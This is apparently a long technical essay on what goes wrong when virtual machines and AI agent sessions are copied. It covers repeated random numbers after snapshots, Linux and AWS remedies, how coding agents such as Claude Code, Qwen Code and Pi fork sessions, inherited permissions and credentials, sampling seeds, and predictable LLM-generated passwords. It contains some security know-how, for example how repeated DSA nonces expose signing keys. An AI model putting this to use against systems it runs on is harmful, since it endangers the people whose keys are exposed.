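| Fork handlers | Run in the parent and child | Do not run |
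| Memory marked MADV_WIPEONFORK | Zeros in the child | Unchanged |
| The kernel's random number generator | One generator, outside both processes | A copy in each machine |

The last row matters most, because a program can no longer rely on the kernel to give each copy different bytes. The copies may run at the same time or, as the Mbed TLS guide to cloned generators notes, one after another.

### Browsers and a web server in 2010

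Security experts once recommended browsing the web in a virtual machine, so that the user could return to a clean snapshot after visiting a malicious site. In 2010, Ristenpart and Yilek showed in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* that this precaution could expose the user's encrypted connections.

At the time, a browser usually began such a connection by choosing a random number, the premaster secret, and sending it to the server encrypted with the server's public key. Both sides then calculated the session keys from this secret and two values sent unencrypted. If a browser sent the same premaster secret to two sites, the owner of one could decrypt recorded traffic between the browser and the other.

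Ristenpart and Yilek opened a browser, took a snapshot, resumed it and visited one server. They then resumed the same snapshot and visited a second server. They did this three times for each browser, under two hypervisors, VMware and VirtualBox.

- Firefox 3.5 on Windows XP and Firefox 3.0 on Ubuntu sent both servers the same secret every time. Moving the mouse enough prevented this, because Firefox mixed new data into its generator after every 100 mouse events.
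- Chrome 4.0 on Ubuntu also repeated the secret every time if it had visited an encrypted page before the snapshot. Otherwise the secrets differed, presumably because Chrome had not yet seeded its generator.
- Chrome 3.0, Internet Explorer 6 and Safari 4 on Windows never sent one secret to both servers. They sometimes sent the same server the same secret twice, which violates the TLS standard but offered no obvious attack.

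The web server Apache had a worse fault, which let an attacker recover its long-term DSA signing key. Apache seeded its random number generator when it started, and before each request it mixed in the time in seconds, the process ID and part of the stack. In two machines resumed from one snapshot, the process ID and the stack were usually the same, so only the time could make the random numbers differ. But a resumed machine's clock continues from the time of the snapshot until something corrects it. If both machines took the same number of seconds to start answering, an attacker who connected to each one at that moment received two signatures with the same nonce and could calculate the key.

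Ristenpart and Yilek wrote a script that tried to connect to the server every 0.1 seconds. In each setting, they resumed the server five times and compared all ten pairs of trials.

| Hypervisor | Machine corrects its clock | Host computer restarted before every trial | Pairs with the same signing randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMware | No | No | 6 of 10 |
| VMware | No | Yes | 1 of 10 |
| VirtualBox | Yes | No | 10 of 10 |
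| VirtualBox | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| VMware | Yes | No | 0 of 10 |
| VMware | Yes | Yes | 3 of 10 |

Correcting the clock often didn't help, because the machine began to accept connections before it had set the right time. The results depended mainly on how regular the start-up was, and VirtualBox's was very regular. Five trials per setting are too few to estimate rates reliably, but an attacker needs only one matching pair.

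As a partial remedy, Ristenpart and Yilek proposed hashing each random number together with the message and other inputs before using it. They also considered having programs draw fresh bytes from the operating system just before each use, but doubted this would be enough, since resuming from the snapshot also resets the operating system's generator.

### Linux's generator after a snapshot

Everspaugh, Zhai and colleagues, in *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG*, tested this in 2014 and found that the doubt was justified. Programs on Linux can get random bytes by reading a special file, /dev/urandom. The kernel of that period collected the timing of hardware events in a small buffer, moved it from there to a main pool, and moved data from the main pool to a separate pool that supplied /dev/urandom. New data could get stuck at each stage:

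- If the kernel estimated that the last pool still held enough unpredictable data, it answered requests of up to seven bytes without fetching anything new.
- Event timings stayed in the buffer until there had been 64 interrupts or a second had passed. Under the hypervisor Xen, seven of eight snapshots gave repeated output for this reason, for up to 1.7 seconds after resuming. Under VMware, none of 20 did.
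- The main pool passed nothing on while the kernel's estimate of its unpredictability was below 192 bits. Snapshots taken in this condition gave repeated output for the full 30 seconds of the test under both hypervisors. When another program kept draining the main pool, the repeats lasted for all 120 seconds of a longer test.

Logging in to prepare the machine for a snapshot was typically enough to cause the low estimate by accident, because the login started new processes and the kernel used up random data on their stack canaries and memory layouts.

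To see whether this could expose a real secret, Everspaugh and colleagues had a machine generate an RSA key with OpenSSL immediately after resuming. The private half of an RSA key is essentially two large prime numbers, and anyone who knows one can calculate the other from the public half. They resumed each of 27 snapshots twice, and in one case both keys contained the same prime. In many other cases /dev/urandom also repeated its output, but OpenSSL had mixed in leftover memory contents, which differed because address space layout randomisation had changed the locations of data in memory. With that randomisation turned off, 23 of 30 snapshots produced identical private keys. Leftover memory had also hidden the recycled-process-ID fault on Fedora, but it was not reliable protection in either case.

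Other systems had the same weakness. FreeBSD's generator repeated its output for up to 100 seconds. On Windows 7, two of the three interfaces tested gave identical sequences for the full 30-minute experiment, with no sign of diverging.

One generator in the Linux kernel, which supplied random values for canaries and memory layouts, produced no repeats in 50 resumptions under VMware or 10,000 under Xen. It mixed in the processor's cycle counter at every draw, so tiny differences in timing gave the copies different outputs. Everspaugh and colleagues used the same idea in Whirlwind, their replacement for the Linux generators. Whirlwind also gathered fresh timing data as soon as a machine resumed, which took 0.7 milliseconds on average.

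### The virtual machine generation ID

The hypervisor can detect when it is starting a copy, so the usual fix is for it to notify the machine. Microsoft introduced a signal for this, the virtual machine generation ID, with Windows Server 2012. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies the ID as a random 128-bit number that the hypervisor places in the machine's memory. The hypervisor changes the number when it restores a snapshot or backup, clones the machine, or replaces it with a recovered copy after a disaster. The number stays the same when the machine pauses, restarts or moves to another host while running, because in these cases the machine continues from a given state only once.

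Linux has used the ID since version 5.18, released in 2022. Donenfeld's *Random number generator enhancements for Linux 5.17 and 5.18* (2022) explains that his driver hashes the new ID into the kernel's generator. The ID has to differ between the copies, but it doesn't have to be secret, because the rest of the generator's state is.

Chalios writes in *acpi*, an addition to the documentation of Amazon's hypervisor Firecracker, that Firecracker writes the new ID and sends a notification before it lets the machine's processors run. The kernel then has to handle the notification, and a program may draw a random number before the kernel does so. If Firecracker starts two machines from one snapshot, the same program running in both could therefore draw the same number.

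| Step | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| The processors start | Generator in state S | Generator in state S |
| The program draws a number | 5813 | 5813 |
| The kernel handles the notification | New state from S and A's ID | New state from S and B's ID |
| The program draws another number | 2046 | 9377 |
| The program uses the first number as a nonce | 5813 | 5813 |

According to Donenfeld, the change reduced the period of risk from five minutes to microseconds. It can't remove the risk entirely, and his message accompanying the code quotes Microsoft admitting the same about Windows 10. On the kernel's mailing list, another developer pointed out that a program could open a TLS connection in that interval. He proposed that machines block their network connections before a suspend and reopen them only when everything was ready. Donenfeld agreed that the interval was a problem but wanted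 a simpler solution, a small counter that the hypervisor would increase. The kernel could check a counter before each draw, whereas checking a 16-byte ID every time is cumbersome.

Since version 6.8, Linux has also sent a message to ordinary programs once it has handled the notification. A program can avoid the interval by waiting for this message, but only if its programmer knew about the problem. For complete safety on versions 5.18 and later, Chalios recommends the older method, in which the operator reseeds the kernel's generator by hand before any customer's code resumes.

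NetBSD's *Problem Report #58632* (2024) recorded that two of the system's random number functions did not reseed after a virtual machine was copied. In response, a developer wrote a driver for the ID.

Other parts of the kernel can also respond when the ID changes. WireGuard, which creates encrypted network tunnels, was the first to do so. It deletes its session keys so that two copies of a virtual machine can't use the same key and nonce.

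A new ID shows that a machine has been copied, but not which secrets the copy should replace. A server that takes over after a disaster should keep the key its users recognise it by, while a hundred machines started from a public image should each have their own. The ID changes in both cases, so someone still has to decide whether to replace the key.

The ID also notifies only the copy, not the original. In LWN's *Comments on "Random numbers and virtual-machine forks"*, a developer of the OCaml programming language compared this with the way OCaml starts a thread. The parent splits its random number generator's state into two that behave independently, keeps one and gives the other to the new thread. A hypervisor can't arrange such a split if it doesn't notify the original. Having each copy skip ahead by a fixed amount would also fail, because copies of the same original would all skip to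 the same place. The only remaining option is to mix something unique into each copy's generator state.

### Values that the kernel cannot renew

Even if the kernel reseeded instantly, a program's own copied values would not change. Brooker and colleagues list several such values that are unrelated to encryption. Many systems label database records and requests with long random identifiers called UUIDs. If a program chose one before the snapshot, every copy may use it for a different record, which can corrupt the data or make the logs misleading. Programs also use random delays so that they don't all retry a failed request together. Identical copies choose the same delays, so they may overload the server again. When several machines use a protocol to reach a joint decision, each needs its own identity, which the copies lack.

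Duplicated network settings cause similar trouble. *#snapsafety*, the abstract of a 2024 FOSDEM talk, gives the example of two machines on one network with the same configuration.

Brooker and colleagues proposed two additions to Linux that would let programs deal with such values. MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND, modelled on MADV_WIPEONFORK, would clear marked memory before the snapshot, so marked secrets would never reach the snapshot file. A library could also use the same code to reseed after a fork and after a resume. SysGenId was a counter that programs could read or wait on. It also let a cloud service's operator hold back new requests until every program using the counter had confirmed the change.

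Checking for a change adds little to the running time of a program that does substantial work for each number. In tests, the check didn't measurably slow OpenSSL's generator, but it made a program that only added one to a nonce run 13 times slower. These measurements suggest that the rand maintainer's objection to checking at every call is sound for very fast generators but weak for ordinary cryptographic ones.

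Neither addition solves the problem in the last row of the table above, where the program drew 5813 before the kernel reseeded and used it afterwards. Any number drawn before a snapshot and used after it has the same problem. To prevent this, a program would have to draw, use and discard each value in one step that no snapshot could interrupt, and Brooker and colleagues note that systems generally can't guarantee this. They recommend a barrier outside the program instead. AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running customers' code on demand, can provide one because it decides when each machine receives a request and can wait until the reseeding has finished. This works as long as the customer's code doesn't keep random values from one request to the next.

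Progress since then has been slow. In the conference talk *#snapsafe*, Chalios (2022) said that the kernel's random number generator was now safe, but that all other generators and UUIDs were still identical after a copy. According to the FOSDEM abstract, ordinary programs still lacked proper mechanisms two years later.

### What AWS requires of developers

AWS therefore leaves part of the work to its customers. A Lambda feature called SnapStart initialises a function once, takes a snapshot and starts copies from it. Lambda reseeds the kernel's random number generator in each copy. AWS's *Handling uniqueness with Lambda SnapStart* tells developers to create unique identifiers, secrets and random seeds only after the copy has started, or to replace them in a hook, which is code that runs immediately after the restore.

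Random number libraries that read directly from the kernel are safe, but those that keep their own state need separate attention. AWS supplies a modified OpenSSL. Developers who use another version, or a relative such as BoringSSL or LibreSSL, must switch to a compatible library or discard the library's stored state themselves. Rust programs that use rand's usual generator must call its reseeding function after every restore. AWS also offers a tool that searches Java code for values the programmer wrongly assumed to be unique.

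Code can follow this advice and still produce duplicates. In AWS's own Python example, the function waits until after the restore, seeds an ordinary random number generator with the time in milliseconds, and picks a "unique number" between 1 and 10,000. Two copies that do this in the same millisecond get the same number. Even with perfect randomness, about 120 copies would have an even chance of at least one match. The example creates the number at the right time, but an identifier needs a far larger range and a better source of randomness.

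In June, AWS (2026) introduced Lambda MicroVMs, small virtual machines that run code written by users or by AI and can serve as sandboxes for agents. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* explains that a developer first builds an image, which includes a snapshot of the running application, and that every new machine resumes from that snapshot. An idle machine can also be suspended and later resumed with its memory intact, for up to eight hours of total running time. Resuming a suspended machine creates no copy, so the uniqueness problem arises at launch, when several machines can start from the same snapshot.

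According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, the image holds the memory of every running process (including background programs), all files on the disk, and open network connections and file descriptors. The advice on unique values and random numbers is much the same as for SnapStart, and the hook for replacing them is named /run. Connections opened while AWS builds the image may no longer work, so programs should check them and reconnect if necessary. AWS's client libraries usually do this automatically.

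AWS also lists cached credentials among the things that all SnapStart copies share. A login token obtained before the snapshot could be in use on many machines at once, and the service that issued it might treat them all as one client.

This method suits an image that the developer prepares before any agent starts work, because the developer can check what the build created and list it in the hook. It is harder to apply to a sandbox copied mid-task, which E2B's snapshots allow. By then the agent may have generated a password, written an identifier into a configuration file or started a server with its own key. The developer could not have listed these values in a hook written before they existed.

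## Forked agent sessions and what the copy is told

Several coding agents also let a developer fork a session by copying only the conversation rather than the whole machine, so that a second agent continues from everything the first has read and written. Each product has its own rules for the files on disk, the login tokens and the work in progress.

### A fork or a fresh subagent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can give part of a task to a subagent, a second agent that works separately and reports back. An ordinary subagent starts with a fresh conversation. Anthropic explains that it gets a message about the task from the main agent, but doesn't see the earlier discussion or the files the main agent has read. A fork is a subagent that starts with the main agent's whole conversation and has the same system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), tools and model. Its tool calls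 stay out of the main agent's conversation, and only its final result comes back.

Choosing between a forked agent and a fresh subagent resembles choosing between fork() and posix_spawn(). Suppose the user said an hour ago that nobody may touch the old database. A fork has that instruction in its context, but a fresh subagent has it only if the main agent repeated it in the task message. Anthropic warns developers that this message is the only content they can pass from parent to subagent.

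Even a fresh subagent usually loads the project's instruction files and the state of the code repository. Unless someone restricts it, it also gets most of the main agent's tools and the same permission mode, the setting that determines which actions need the user's approval. posix_spawn() has a similar weakness, since the new process inherits the parent's open file descriptors by default.

Forks are useful for tasks that need a lot of background, or for several attempts from the same point. They are a poor choice for an independent check because a fork's context already includes every argument made for the design it is supposed to question. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) points out that Claude Code can now start forks on its own by default, so it may send work for review to a copy of the conversation that produced it.

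Claude Code has three other ways to copy a session:

- /fork copies the conversation into a new session that runs in the background. According to Anthropic's *Agent view*, the copy keeps the model, the permission mode and any "don't ask again" permissions. In July 2026 the same command still started a subagent fork, which now has the command /subtask.
- /branch copies the conversation and moves the user into the copy. The program keeps running, so permissions that the user gave for the session still apply.
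- --fork-session makes the same copy in a new process. Soldani notes that this process starts without the session's permissions.

A user who forgets which command does what may therefore give a copy more freedom than intended. Claude Code is stricter about some other settings. For example, /fork will not copy a session started with a replaced system prompt, because the copy would not inherit that prompt. The Unix call would make the incomplete copy, and the programmer would have to find out what was missing.

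Opening the same session in two terminals, without forking it, is much like sharing an open file description. Anthropic warns that messages from both terminals become interleaved in one transcript.

### What other products copy

OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes a command for the coding agent Codex that copies a conversation's stored history into a new thread with its own ID. Agno's *Fork and resume runs from a known-good checkpoint* (2026) announces a similar feature for Agno's agent framework, which saves a checkpoint after each batch of tool calls so that a developer can fork a long run from the last good checkpoint instead of starting again. In LangChain, another framework, a subagent sees only its task by default, but LangChain's *SubAgent* also lists a "fork" mode that gives it the parent's conversation.

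Most session forks copy the conversation but not the files. Anthropic stresses to developers who fork sessions through its software development kit that a fork's edits change the real files and are visible to every session in the same directory. If a fork renames a function, the original's context still shows the old name, so the original may write code that calls a function that no longer exists.

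One remedy is a worktree, a second working directory that the version-control program git creates for the same project. A Claude Code subagent fork can have one, and a session copied with /fork normally creates one before it edits code. The framework pydantic-deep instead uses copy-on-write for files, according to Vstorm's *Live Run Forking*. Each branch reads the parent's files but writes its changes to a separate layer. When someone picks a winning branch, the framework writes that branch's changes to the parent's files and discards the others.

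Vstorm also tries to keep budgets from multiplying when an agent forks. In its example, three branches may each spend $2, but together they may spend only $5. When their total passes $5, the framework stops every branch still running. Vstorm describes the cap as best-effort, so the branches may overshoot it somewhat.

In TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications, a fork gets both the conversation and the files. TanStack's *Branch From a Version* requires the system to copy the chosen checkpoint and its conversation in one step into an empty thread, which prevents partial copies and stops a fork from overwriting an existing conversation. In the example application, each fork gets a new sandbox with the saved files. The agent in that sandbox installs any missing software packages and starts its own preview of the web page, so the fork doesn't depend on the original's running processes.

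Credentials get less attention. *Pi Fork*, by elpapi42, describes an extension for the coding agent Pi that starts each fork as a new process, which inherits the parent's environment variables. These are named settings that a program receives when it starts, and developers often keep access tokens in them. The extension's settings let a user change a variable's value for the fork but not remove the variable. Soldani notes that Claude Code's shell commands also inherit any secrets in its environment. The original and the copy use the same token to log in to the same account, so revoking it would cut off both.

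The table sorts the main parts by treatment. An empty cell means that the documentation leaves the point open.

| Way of forking | Duplicates | Shares | Renews | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, subagent fork | Conversation, system prompt, tool list | Files, unless the fork has its own worktree; lasting permissions | Final message, which sets the task | Ability to fork again |
| Claude Code, /fork | Conversation, model, permission mode, "don't ask again" permissions | Files, if worktrees are off or unavailable | Session ID and usually the worktree | |
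| Claude Code, --fork-session | Conversation | Files in the same directory | Session ID | Permissions given for the session |
| Codex | Stored history | | Thread ID | |
| Pi extension | Current branch of the conversation; environment variables, with any credentials in them | Accounts behind those credentials | Process, final message | |
| pydantic-deep | Conversation; files, by copy-on-write | Channel for messages between agents | Queue of incoming messages | To-do list |
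| TanStack | Conversation, saved files | | Thread ID, sandbox | Files the agent is still writing |

In Claude Code, a copy's permissions depend on how it was made. A copy made with /fork has its own set, and one made with --fork-session inherits none of the original session's permissions. A subagent fork and the main agent share permissions, so if the fork asks to run a command and the user allows such commands for the rest of the session, the main agent may run them too.

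### One key-value cache for several forks

Without a shared cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole inherited conversation for every fork. PagedAttention, the 2023 method behind vLLM, avoids this by sharing cache blocks through copy-on-write.

Suppose an agent has a context of 100,000 tokens and forks four times, and each fork adds 2,000 tokens.

| | Separate caches | Shared blocks |
|---|---|---|
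| Inherited context | 4 × 100,000 = 400,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| New text | 4 × 2,000 = 8,000 tokens | 4 × 2,000 = 8,000 tokens |
| Total | 408,000 tokens | 108,000 tokens |
| Memory at 0.8 megabytes per token | 326 gigabytes | 86 gigabytes |

The last row uses the figure for the 13-billion-parameter model described earlier. With blocks of 16 tokens, the inherited context fills exactly 6,250 blocks, so the forks start new blocks and copy nothing. If the context were eight tokens longer, the last block would be half full, and each fork would copy those eight tokens before adding its own, for a total of 32 extra tokens.

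A developer who rents a model can't make the provider's server fork a cache. Instead, the fork sends an ordinary request that begins with the same text as the parent's, and the server reuses its stored results if the beginning matches. Anthropic calls this prompt caching. The blogger finisky, in *How Forked Sub-Agents Share Prompt Cache for 90% Savings*, explains it as key-value cache sharing and puts the discount on the matching part at 90%. At that rate, the 400,000 inherited tokens in the four forks' first requests cost as much as 40,000 ordinary ones. The discount suggests that the server avoided repeating the work, but it doesn't show whether all four forks read a single copy in memory.

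To reuse the parent's cache, a fork's prompt has to begin with exactly the same text, because the stored results for each token depend on all the text before it. If the fork's system prompt differs in its first word, nothing after that word can come from the cache. A different model can't use the stored results either, and LangChain warns of cache misses when a forked subagent runs on a different model from its parent.

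This gives designers a financial reason to let a fork inherit everything. The tool descriptions are part of the text that has to match, so removing a tool the fork shouldn't use would make its context more expensive to process. Claude Code keeps the descriptions identical. Its subagents can start other subagents only to a limited depth, three layers by default. At that depth, Claude Code removes the tool for starting subagents from an ordinary subagent, but a fork keeps the tool and gets an error if it tries to use it. The error enforces the limit just as effectively as removing the tool would, but a designer who relies on errors for every forbidden tool has to remember to block each one.

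### How the copy learns that it is a copy

On Unix, fork() returns different results to the parent and the child, so a program can check which it is. A language model gets no such result, so it can learn only from its context that it is running in a copy, but the part of the context it inherited describes the original's work.

The log may show no sign of the fork. *Fork — branching for Durable Streams* (Balegas and Willis, 2026) describes a service that stores agents' session logs and forks them by copy-on-write. A log of ten thousand messages forks as quickly as one of three. Readers of the new log see one continuous sequence, and only separate metadata shows where the fork happened. This is convenient for software written to read ordinary logs, but an agent that receives only the messages can't tell that another agent has the same history.

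The Pi extension's last message to the child is a notice that begins "You are a fork of the main agent", followed by an explanation that the child has the full session above and an instruction to complete the task below "and nothing beyond it". elpapi42 leaves the system prompt unchanged and puts the notice at the end so that the long inherited part can still come from the cache. The child therefore reads the whole conversation as if it were the main agent before it reaches the notice identifying it as a fork.

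Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, comes closer to the way fork() returns different results to the parent and the child. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* explains that the agent forks by calling a tool, and the parent immediately gets a placeholder as the tool's result. In the child's history, the program follows the same call with a placeholder result and the child's instructions. It then adds a short acknowledgement of those instructions, which appears in the agent's name although no model wrote it, and a final message, "Begin."

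Claude Code tells a copy made with /fork to create its own worktree before changing code. If the original was working in a worktree and the copy starts outside it, Claude Code also tells the copy never to enter that worktree, edit files in it or run commands in it.

A notice works only if the model acts on it. Neither elpapi42 nor Qwen gives figures for how often forks act on their notices, but the designers don't rely on notices alone. Qwen Code puts a marker in the child's first instructions. When an agent tries to fork, the program searches the agent's history for the marker and refuses if it finds it. Claude Code also refuses forks of forks. Inside a git repository, if a background session should have its own worktree, Anthropic also blocks the session's file-editing tools until it has moved there.

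Anthropic writes that an instruction telling a model not to start subagents unless asked "only steers Claude", so developers should set limits as well. The same probably applies to a notice telling a model that it is a fork. The notice can help the model interpret the earlier conversation, but a rule that must never be broken needs a check outside the model.

These checks can fail. Qwen's search works only while the marker remains in the history, so if a program replaced old messages with a summary that omitted the marker, the child could fork again. LibreSSL's process ID check had a similar weakness.

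Some designers allow forks of forks but limit their number. By default, pydantic-deep allows ten branches per fork and one further level of forking. If every first-level branch created ten more, one agent could have 110 branches, which is a good reason for a shared spending cap.

### A promise in two contexts

In a hypothetical case, an agent tells a client, "I will send you the sales report by five." At three o'clock, the user forks the agent so that the copy can try a different layout. Both contexts now contain that sentence, and nothing in it indicates which agent has to keep the promise.

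The table applies three of fork()'s rules to the promise.

| Model for the promise | If both agents continue | If only the copy continues |
|---|---|---|
| Copied memory | Maria may get two reports | Maria gets one report |
| Lock that stays with the parent | Maria gets one report, from the parent | Maria gets none unless someone transfers the lock |
| Timer cancelled in the copy | The parent sends its report, but the copy may send one too | Maria may get none, because nothing reminds the copy |

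If memory is copied, the two reports may also contradict each other, since the agents have been working separately for two hours. Telling both agents only that another agent has the same task would not be enough to prevent mistakes, because each might leave the task to the other.

Cancelling the timer removes the reminder, but the promise stays in the conversation. Similarly, pydantic-deep starts a new branch with an empty to-do list, but the branch's copied history may include the discussion in which the agent wrote the old list. The branch could read that discussion and start on the old tasks again.

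The lock fits this case best, because both agents can know about the promise while only one may act on it. The lock also needs a rule for what happens when the parent stops. In pydantic-deep, the parent's run continues with the winning branch's history, and in TanStack's example the user keeps one of several branches. If the parent held the lock and the user kept only the fork, Maria would get no report even though the fork had one ready.

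Claude Code has tasks that resemble alarms. A user can schedule tasks within a session, and according to Anthropic, Claude Code restores those that haven't expired when it reloads a saved conversation. Soldani infers that such tasks also continue after /branch, though he could not confirm it from the documentation. If he is right, a user could branch a session at three o'clock, reopen the original in another terminal and have the same five o'clock task pending in both.

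If a background command or subagent stopped along with the old Claude Code process, the reloaded conversation contains a note that it didn't finish. A similar note could help a fork. For example, a note that the original agent will send Maria's report would settle who is responsible, as long as the copy followed it.

A missing record can also cause an agent to repeat work. Claude Code can move a session into the background while a shell command is running. If the command takes too long, Claude Code may stop it and move the session anyway. Anthropic warns that the agent then has no record that the command started and may run it again. If the command had already sent half of a batch of emails, some people could get the same email twice.

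### TanStack's writer lease

TanStack has an ownership rule for one kind of work, saving a version of a thread's workspace. A run must first hold the thread's writer lease, a lock that allows one writer at a time. TanStack's *Let the Agent Save and Fork* says that if an agent asks for another save while its own run holds the lease, the request fails with an error, and the developer has to save from another thread or wait until the run ends. This is better than waiting forever, which a thread in an ordinary program might do if it tried to take the same lock twice.

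A fork takes the writer lease on the new thread, while the original run keeps the lease on its own.

| Step | Lease on the original thread | Lease on the new thread |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works | Held by its run | The thread doesn't exist |
| The agent requests a fork | Still held by its run | Taken by the fork operation |
| The agent requests a save during the run | Still held, so the save fails | Unaffected |

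The fork can succeed while the agent is still working because it copies a saved checkpoint and leaves out files the agent is still writing. The model can choose which checkpoint to copy, but the developer's code creates the new thread's ID, as the Unix kernel assigns the child's process ID. So the model can't direct a fork into somebody else's thread.

Like the POSIX rule for process-owned locks, this rule never gives the copy the original's lock. The copy can get its own lease because the fork also creates a second workspace for that lease to protect. Maria's report is different because both agents in the example would send it to the same person. Each could hold a valid lease on its own thread and still email her. To prevent that, the email service or a program in front of it would have to refuse a report from any agent that didn't hold a lease on the promise itself.

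## Whether copies of an agent make the same random choices

Suppose a user forks an agent into ten copies and asks each to set up a server with its own password. The copies start with the same context, so their passwords can differ only if something varies while the model produces the text. The random draw that picks each token varies, and so does rounding in the model's calculations. Neither helps much if training has made one password far more likely than the others.

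### The draw that picks each token

At each step the model calculates a score zᵢ for every possible next token i. The sampler, the part of the software that picks the token, turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the sampler favours high scores. Division by zero is undefined, so programs handle a temperature of 0 by always taking the token with the highest score.

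If two copies draw independently, the chance that both pick token i is pᵢ × pᵢ. The chance that they pick the same token, whichever it is, is therefore

P(agreement) = Σ pᵢ².

The formula also works for whole answers, such as names or passwords. If one password has a probability of 0.3, both copies write it 9% of the time, and any matches on other passwords add to the total match rate.

Say an agent has to name a test user, and its model gives Anna a score of 2, Ben 1 and Clara 0.

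| Temperature | Anna | Ben | Clara | Chance that two independent copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 77% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 51% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 39% |

The last column assumes that each copy has its own seed, the number that sets a random number generator's starting state. Two copies with the same seed draw the same random numbers, so they make the same choice every time, at any temperature. In an example from the documentation of Cohere, a company that rents out models, a program requests a random word twice with the seed 45 and gets "onomatopoeia" both times.

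Copies that get the same random draws can still make different choices if their contexts differ, for instance because one copy has received a notice that it is a fork. At a temperature of 1, Anna covers draws up to 0.67 and Ben covers draws from 0.67 to 0.91, so a draw of 0.80 picks Ben. If the notice raises Anna's probability to 0.85, the same draw picks Anna.

### How vLLM seeds several answers

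If a caller asks vLLM for four answers to one request and sets the seed to 42, vLLM's source code assigns the answers seeds 42, 43, 44 and 45. Without a seed, all four use the server's shared random number generator, which advances after each draw.

Giving each answer in a request a different seed doesn't stop forked agents from sharing seeds, because they send separate requests. If the program that runs the agent uses a fixed seed of 42 and the fork copies that setting, both agents use 42. Adding one to the copy's seed may not be enough. If each agent asks for four answers, one uses seeds 42 to 45 and the other uses 43 to 46, so they share three seeds.

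The common generator also has a seed. vLLM's *Reproducibility* explains that the seed is 0 by default and that users can't leave it unset, because some methods of speeding up the model need several worker processes to draw the same tokens. A developer who starts a separate server for each copy therefore starts their generators in the same state by default, much as a parent process does for its children when it seeds OpenSSL before forking.

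Developers who rent a model have less control over its randomness. OpenAI promises only a "best effort" to repeat an answer when the seed is the same, and Microsoft warns that answers still vary fairly often, especially long ones. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user complains that OpenAI's newer Responses interface has no seed setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting. Without a seed setting, a developer can't give each copy of an agent its own seed, though there is also no risk of copying one by accident.

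### Rounding and the size of the batch

At a temperature of 0 the model makes no random draw, so two copies with the same context should write the same text, but in practice they often don't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large Qwen model, sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting, produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Two runs picked at random agree at that point about 98% of the time (0.992² + 0.008²), but the runs diverged further after it, and the most common complete text appeared only 78 times.

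The differences arise because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A model server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. An agent's text can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines replied that the calculations for running a language model normally don't depend on that order, so an identical batch gives an identical result. When its engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts came out the same,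 which is strong evidence for their explanation. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the number format affects whether a model gives the same answer each time. It tested four fairly small models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always taking the token with the highest probability. Over 90% of one model's answers to a set of maths problems differed between combinations with the common 16-bit format BF16, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers.

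In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. A single changed word can change the course of a model's reasoning. On a set of 30 competition problems, one model's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens.

Rounding differences are a poor substitute for random draws because they change a choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines notes that a request's position in the batch doesn't affect its result in most matrix multiplication software. Two identical copies that the server always handles in the same batch may therefore never make different choices.

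Rounding differences are enough to prevent exact repetition. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restored agent may write a different payment reference even at a temperature of 0, which can lead to a double payment.

Developers who need exact repetition can now get it on their own servers. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta mode that makes the output independent of the batch, though only on the same hardware and version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a similar mode in SGLang, another serving program. That mode also lets each request have its own seed. Separate seeds matter more in these modes because rounding differences no longer make copies with the same seed diverge.

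### The password in 18 of 50 conversations

Even with separate seeds, copies often make the same choice. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular describes sending Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations at a temperature of 0.7. Of the 50 passwords, 18 were `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`.

| Temperature | Conversations | Times Claude wrote this password |
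|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 18 |
| 1, the highest Claude allowed | 10 | 2 |

At 0.7, the password's share was 36%, so by the agreement formula, the chance that two conversations produce the same password is at least 0.36², or 13%. In the list, 156 of the 1,225 possible pairs match, or 12.7%. This figure is slightly lower because the count doesn't compare a password with itself. At the same share, the chance that at least two of ten copies write this password is about 92%.

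These figures come from fresh conversations. A forked agent has a long context, which may make its most common password more or less likely, or replace it with another. The copies would still share that context.

Exact repeats were much rarer with other models. GPT-5.2's 50 first suggestions contain one repeat, and Gemini 3 Flash's 50 passwords contain none. But these passwords are easier to guess than they look. Irregular measured their strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. A random 16-character password of this kind has about 98 bits, and Claude's had an estimated 27. A 20-character password from GPT-5.2 had about 20 bits instead of more than 120, so an attacker might find it in about a million guesses.

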